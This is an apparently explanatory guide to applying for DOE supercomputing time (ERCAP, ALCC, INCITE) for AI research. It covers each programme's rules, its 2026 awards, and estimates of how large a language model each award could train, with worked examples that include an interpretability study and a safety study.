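Suppose a university group without DOE funding wants to study a 7-billion-parameter model that predicts whether a new material will be stable. The model is open-weight, meaning its trained parameters are public. The group wants to know which internal features the predictions depend on and whether those features match known chemistry.

DOE Mission Science is probably the right class, and ASCR is the most natural programme. DOE Office of Science's *FY 2026 Advanced Scientific Computing Research Budget Request* includes AI in ASCR's mission to advance applied mathematics and computer science. DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Request Narrative ASCR* also supports work on scientific AI that can produce high-precision answers. The group's relevance statement should show that the project will advance computer science and produce methods other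 scientists can use. It could read:

> This project will develop methods for checking how AI models reach scientific predictions. The methods will help researchers find predictions that depend on errors in the training data. This work supports ASCR's mission to advance computer science, including AI.

The group could instead apply to the materials division of Basic Energy Sciences, whose GPU pool was more than five times as large in AY 2025. It would need to explain what the project could teach materials scientists, such as a new rule for predicting stability. If the group mainly cares about the methods, ASCR is a better fit. Either way, it should first ask the allocation manager whether the programme accepts projects without DOE funding.

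The model's parameters take up about 14 GB at 16-bit precision, so it should run on one 40 GB GPU. The group might plan 300 eight-hour runs to record the model's internal activity, using one GPU each in the shared QOS. It might also plan 50 day-long runs on a full node to train sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate this activity into features a person can examine. The total would be:

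(300 × 8 × 0.25) + (50 × 24 × 1) = 600 + 1,200 = 1,800 GPU node hours

Adding 20% for failed runs brings the request to 2,160, or about 0.6% of ASCR's AY 2025 pool. The group should time a few runs first, on its own GPUs or with an Exploratory award if NERSC confirms that it includes GPU time. Without those tests, the eight-hour and day-long figures are guesses that a reviewer could reasonably question.

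Storage could be a bigger problem. If the model produces 4,096 numbers per layer for each token (a small piece of input), recording one layer for a billion tokens takes about 8.2 terabytes at 16-bit precision. Two layers would use most of the default 20 terabytes. The group should justify a larger quota or process the recordings as it makes them and keep only the results.

The AI for Science call would suit this group less well, because the project mostly uses one GPU at a time and the call favours work that can use Perlmutter at scale and produce new scientific results. The project might have a better chance after a pilot study if the group had found a promising chemical pattern in the model and wanted to test it across many more materials.

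A similar study of a general-purpose chatbot would be harder to justify to any programme. ASCR's mission covers AI research, but the group would need to show how its findings would help scientific computing, for example by also testing the methods on a scientific model.

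## Choosing between ERCAP, ALCC and INCITE for an AI project

INCITE doesn't require a project to serve DOE's mission, so a team that can't find a suitable Office of Science programme can still apply, but most AI projects are too small. Awards usually start at about 500,000 node hours, which in theory is enough to train a language model with 96 billion parameters, and applicants must show that a smaller machine wouldn't do. ALCC offers medium-sized awards, including up to 300,000 GPU node hours on Perlmutter, but the work must already have funding and be relevant to DOE's mission.

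### INCITE's rules for 2027

Researchers from any country can apply to INCITE, whoever funds their work, but DOE has to approve every project. In its call for proposals, INCITE expects to award 500,000 to 2 million node hours on each machine, for one to three years. A team can request time on both Frontier and Aurora. The range isn't strict, since the 2026 project summaries include a catalysis project with 150,000 node hours on Aurora (INCITE, 2026).

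INCITE applicants must show a need for capability computing. Under the program's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, a project should use roughly 20% or more of a major resource, such as a machine's computing power, memory or network, or need hardware that only the leadership facilities have. Frontier has 9,856 nodes, so 20% is about 1,970 nodes, which is more than the total number of GPU nodes on Perlmutter. A team can count many smaller runs together if it has software to manage them and needs the results sooner than a smaller machine could produce them.

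INCITE may also reject a request below 20% of the average award as too small. The 2026 average on Frontier was 827,000 node hours, which would put the threshold at about 165,000. INCITE makes an exception for computer science research that needs a large part of the machine for a short time, which could help a team testing a new training method.

An INCITE proposal includes a project description of up to 15 pages, a table of milestones and measurements of how well the code runs at scale. AI teams should also explain what scientific benefit they expect from training at a larger scale. Oak Ridge and Argonne give out small Director's Discretionary awards for collecting the scaling measurements. In *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar advise applying for one at least two months before the INCITE deadline.

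International panels review each proposal's scientific merit, sometimes with help from a separate data and AI panel, and facility staff assess whether the team is ready to use the machine. A committee of facility leaders then chooses the projects, with potential impact as the most important criterion.

INCITE sets aside 10% of its time for early-career researchers, who must be within ten years of their PhD and must not have led an INCITE project before. Even so, Berrill and colleagues report that 13 of the 37 early-career applicants (35%) succeeded in 2026, compared with 46% of all new proposals.

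Under INCITE, companies can keep their results proprietary if they pay the full cost of the computer time. They must discuss this with INCITE's manager before the call for proposals closes. Using proprietary software or input data doesn't by itself make a project proprietary.

The 2027 INCITE call closed on 15 June 2026, and awards begin on 1 February 2027. If INCITE keeps to this calendar, a team that missed the deadline will have to apply in spring 2027 for time in 2028.

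### INCITE's 2026 awards

INCITE chose 75 projects for 2026 from 143 proposals, according to OLCF (2026), though Berrill and colleagues count 142 proposals. It accepted 19 of 20 renewals but only 56 of 122 new proposals. Reviewers considered 88% of proposals good enough for an award, so many teams missed out only because there wasn't enough computing time. Applicants requested about 2.2 times the available hours on Frontier and 1.8 times those on Aurora.

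Several of the largest awards went to AI projects:

| Project leader | 2026 award in node hours | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| Rick Stevens, Argonne | 3,000,000 Aurora; 75,000 Polaris | AuroraGPT, a family of science language models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters |
| Venkatasubramanian Viswanathan, University of Michigan | 1,000,000 Aurora | Models for discovering materials |
| Daniel Jacobson, Oak Ridge | 750,000 Frontier | Adapting a 400-billion-parameter language model to biology |
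| Silvia Crivelli, Berkeley Lab | 700,000 Frontier; 100,000 Aurora | A 100-billion-parameter model for health records |
| Pei Zhang, Oak Ridge | 650,000 Frontier | A general model of turbulence |

Projects can grow quickly once they have an award. AuroraGPT had 770,000 node hours on Aurora in 2025, according to Argonne National Laboratory, and its 2026 award is about four times as large.

INCITE planned to notify applicants for 2027 awards in November 2026, but the public list of winners may come much later. OLCF's announcement of the 2026 awards is dated April 2026.

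### ALCC's rules

ALCC is open to researchers in universities, laboratories, government agencies and industry. They don't need DOE funding, but they must have funding from some source for the whole length of the award. They must also name the DOE office their work relates to and a programme manager or sponsor. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ* warns that projects without the sponsor's input won't be competitive.

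DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* limits each project's request to 300,000 GPU node hours on Perlmutter, or 2 million node hours on Frontier or Aurora. DOE may reject larger requests without review. Few projects can expect the maximum on Perlmutter, because four such awards would use almost all of ALCC's 1.25 million GPU node hours there. Still, 300,000 GPU node hours is nearly as much as ASCR's entire ERCAP pool for AY 2025.

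Outside experts and staff from the three computing centres review the proposals, and managers from across DOE decide which to accept. They consider relevance to DOE's mission, technical merit and the computing plan. Applicants don't have to prove that their code scales, but DOE asks for any evidence they have.

An ALCC award can last up to three years, with a renewal application each year. Like NERSC, ALCC takes back some unused time, which for 2026–27 happens on 1 November and 1 March. Companies can do some proprietary work if they publish a meaningful part of their results and data.

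The last ALCC deadline was 26 January 2026, for time starting in July. If DOE repeats that schedule, ALCC will be the next chance to request a large award, well before the next INCITE call.

### The three programmes compared

| | ERCAP (DOE Mission Science) | ALCC | INCITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Anyone, with priority for Office of Science projects | Researchers with funding from any source and a named programme manager or sponsor | Researchers from any country, with any funding |
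| Who decides | Managers of one Office of Science programme | Managers from across DOE, after outside review | Facility leaders, after international peer review |
| Main criterion | Value to the programme's mission | Mission relevance, technical merit and computing plan | Potential impact and need for a leadership machine |
| Size | No published maximum | Up to 300,000 Perlmutter GPU node hours, or 2 million on Frontier or Aurora | Usually 500,000 to 2 million node hours per machine |
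| Duration | One year, renewable | One to three years | One to three years |
| Data rules | Open research; no personal, health or export-controlled data without an exception | Rules of the centre that hosts the project | No personal or classified data; teams must declare other sensitive data |
| Staff support | NERSC's general user support | The host centre's general user support | A specialist assigned to each project |

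INCITE assigns a specialist who has experience with the machine and a background in the project's field or a related one, which is an advantage for a team new to AMD or Intel GPUs. Argonne also offers APEX, a programme for teams that apply AI to science at scale. According to ALCF, Argonne's computing facility, APEX provides computer time, staff who work within the project and postdoctoral support.

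### What size of model an award could train

Node hours are hard to compare across machines, so it helps to convert them into the size of language model they could train. The conversion starts with each GPU's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a study of language-model training on several supercomputers, gives 312 teraflops for Perlmutter's A100 and 192 for each half of the AMD MI250X, the GPU card in Frontier. GPU nodes on both machines have four cards, so the peak is 1,248 teraflops per node on Perlmutter and 1,536 on Frontier.

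The estimates below assume that training reaches 40% of peak speed. They also use two common rules of thumb: training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a model should see about 20 tokens per parameter. Together, these give:

compute = peak speed × 40% × time

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 120 × parameters²

For 10,000 GPU node hours on Perlmutter, the calculation is:

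1,248 trillion × 0.4 × 10,000 × 3,600 seconds = 1.8 × 10²² operations

√(1.8 × 10²² ÷ 120) = 12 billion parameters

| Award | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 250 Perlmutter GPU node hours | 2 billion | 39 billion |
| 10,000 Perlmutter GPU node hours | 12 billion | 245 billion |
| 300,000 Perlmutter GPU node hours | 67 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| 500,000 Frontier node hours | 96 billion | 1.9 trillion |
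| 2,000,000 Frontier node hours | 192 billion | 3.8 trillion |

Quadrupling the node hours only doubles the number of parameters a team can train, because a larger model also needs more training text. With NERSC's discount for large jobs, a team that ran all its training on 128 or more nodes in Perlmutter's regular QOS could use 600,000 node hours and be charged for 300,000. That would be enough to train a model with about 95 billion parameters.

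These figures assume the team uses the whole award on one successful run. In practice, the team also needs compute time for tests, smaller experiments and evaluation.

### Why real training runs fall short

Training on Frontier usually reaches less than 40% of peak speed. *Democratizing AI* reports 38% on 4,096 half-cards and 32% on 16,384. An earlier study, *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023), reports 38% for a 22-billion-parameter model and 32% for a trillion-parameter model. At 30% of peak instead of 40%, 500,000 Frontier node hours would train a model with about 83 billion parameters instead of 96 billion.

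*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a 3.5-billion-parameter language model trained with an INCITE award. The model repeats some of its layers, so it can do more reasoning before each word without writing out the steps.

Their first two training runs failed. In the first, the model's internal representations became the same for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the repeated layers, so repeating them more didn't improve its predictions. The team had to change the design and lower the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step.

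Training also slowed on many nodes. Each half-card reached about 109 teraflops on a single node but only 52 to 64 on 512 nodes, or 27–33% of peak. Even that speed required custom communication code to avoid a problem with AMD's interconnect. A team whose software already runs on NVIDIA GPUs can avoid this kind of work by using Perlmutter. Aurora's Intel GPUs could need different changes, and INCITE doesn't let teams transfer hours from one machine to the other.

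The successful run took 21 sessions of up to 12 hours each, or at most 129,000 node hours if every session used 512 nodes. The formula above would predict only about 7,500 node hours for a model of this size trained on 795 billion tokens. The difference is mainly because the model reuses its parameters many times, so training it took about as much arithmetic as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. A team with an unusual model design should therefore base its request on a timed test.

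The 20-token rule can also make the estimates too low. OLMo 2, an open model that Geiping and colleagues compare with their own, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, or more than 570 tokens per parameter. At 40% of peak, repeating that training on Perlmutter would take about 93,000 GPU node hours, compared with 3,300 at 20 tokens per parameter.

Crivelli's work on health records shows how a project can build up to a large model. Berkeley Lab's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program* page lists an award to her of 200,000 Frontier node hours to develop clinical language models. Her team has used INCITE time to train models with 1.6 billion and 13.6 billion parameters on Department of Veterans Affairs records. The models can process only 4,096 tokens at once, while an average patient's history often exceeds 126,000.

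The team now plans a 100-billion-parameter model that can handle longer histories. It will use the model to identify patients at higher risk of suicide and to study how frailty develops. At 30% of peak speed, the project's 700,000 Frontier node hours would be enough to train a model of about 98 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. That would leave no time for a failed run, so the team may need to use less text or a more efficient design.

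The project also suggests that INCITE's ban on personal data doesn't exclude all research on medical records. INCITE's project summary doesn't explain how the team protects the data, but INCITE invites applicants to discuss special security needs with the facilities. A team with similar data should do this before writing a proposal.

### How the Genesis Mission affects access

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. E&E News reports in *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* that federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it. By October 2026, it had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

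The published figures are for research funding. In October, DOE announced $159 million for 12 of the projects but gave no figures for computer time. There is no published evidence that Genesis has taken a fixed share of Perlmutter, Frontier or Aurora from the existing programmes.

Genesis may already affect waiting times on Perlmutter. NERSC lists a QOS called "express_amsc", which has very high priority, custom limits and the normal charge rate. The name probably refers to the American Science Cloud, a DOE project connected with Genesis, but NERSC doesn't explain the name or say who can use the QOS. Its jobs go ahead of regular jobs, so heavy use would make other projects wait longer, though it wouldn't reduce their allocated hours.

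A Genesis grant could also help a team get computer time through ALCC. ALCC requires outside funding and a named programme manager or sponsor, and it gives weight to the administration's priorities. A Genesis project would probably meet both requirements and fit those priorities. The grant would give no formal advantage at INCITE, which accepts projects regardless of funding.

### Mission-led or peer-reviewed selection for AI safety research

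AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control. Much of this work is about general-purpose models, so its value to a particular science programme may not be obvious.

ERCAP suits modest projects because one programme can support work that is useful to it, and the team doesn't have to compete with fusion simulations for a share of an exascale machine. Many safety experiments are this small, like the 2,160-hour study of a materials model described earlier. The drawback is that a few managers decide what counts as relevant, and they could turn down an excellent study of deception in chatbots because it would do little for their programme.

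Peer review gives that study a better chance of being judged on its importance to AI. Geiping and colleagues' award is encouraging because they were testing a new design for language models in general, although two of the researchers work at a DOE laboratory. But INCITE's reviewers compare proposals across very different fields, so a safety project would compete with work on new drugs and fusion reactors. Safety research can also be part of a larger scientific project. Crivelli's team, for example, plans to develop ways to explain its model's predictions to clinicians.

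Even an ambitious safety study may be too small for INCITE. Suppose a team wants to train 20 models with 7 billion parameters each, to test whether removing dangerous text from the training data makes them safer. At 40% of peak speed and 20 tokens per parameter, this would take about 53,000 node hours on Frontier, less than a third of INCITE's approximate minimum, or about 65,000 GPU node hours on Perlmutter. The Perlmutter figure is well within ALCC's limit but equal to 19% of ASCR's AY 2025 pool, so ALCC would be the better choice if the team had funding and could show that the work served DOE's mission.

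With 30-billion-parameter models, the same study would need about 980,000 Frontier node hours, which would make INCITE realistic. Training four models at once on 512 nodes each would also use just over 20% of Frontier. The team would need to explain why smaller models couldn't answer its question.

A US team with a smaller project and no link to DOE could instead try the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme run by DOE and the National Science Foundation. It provides AI computing for research and education in many fields.
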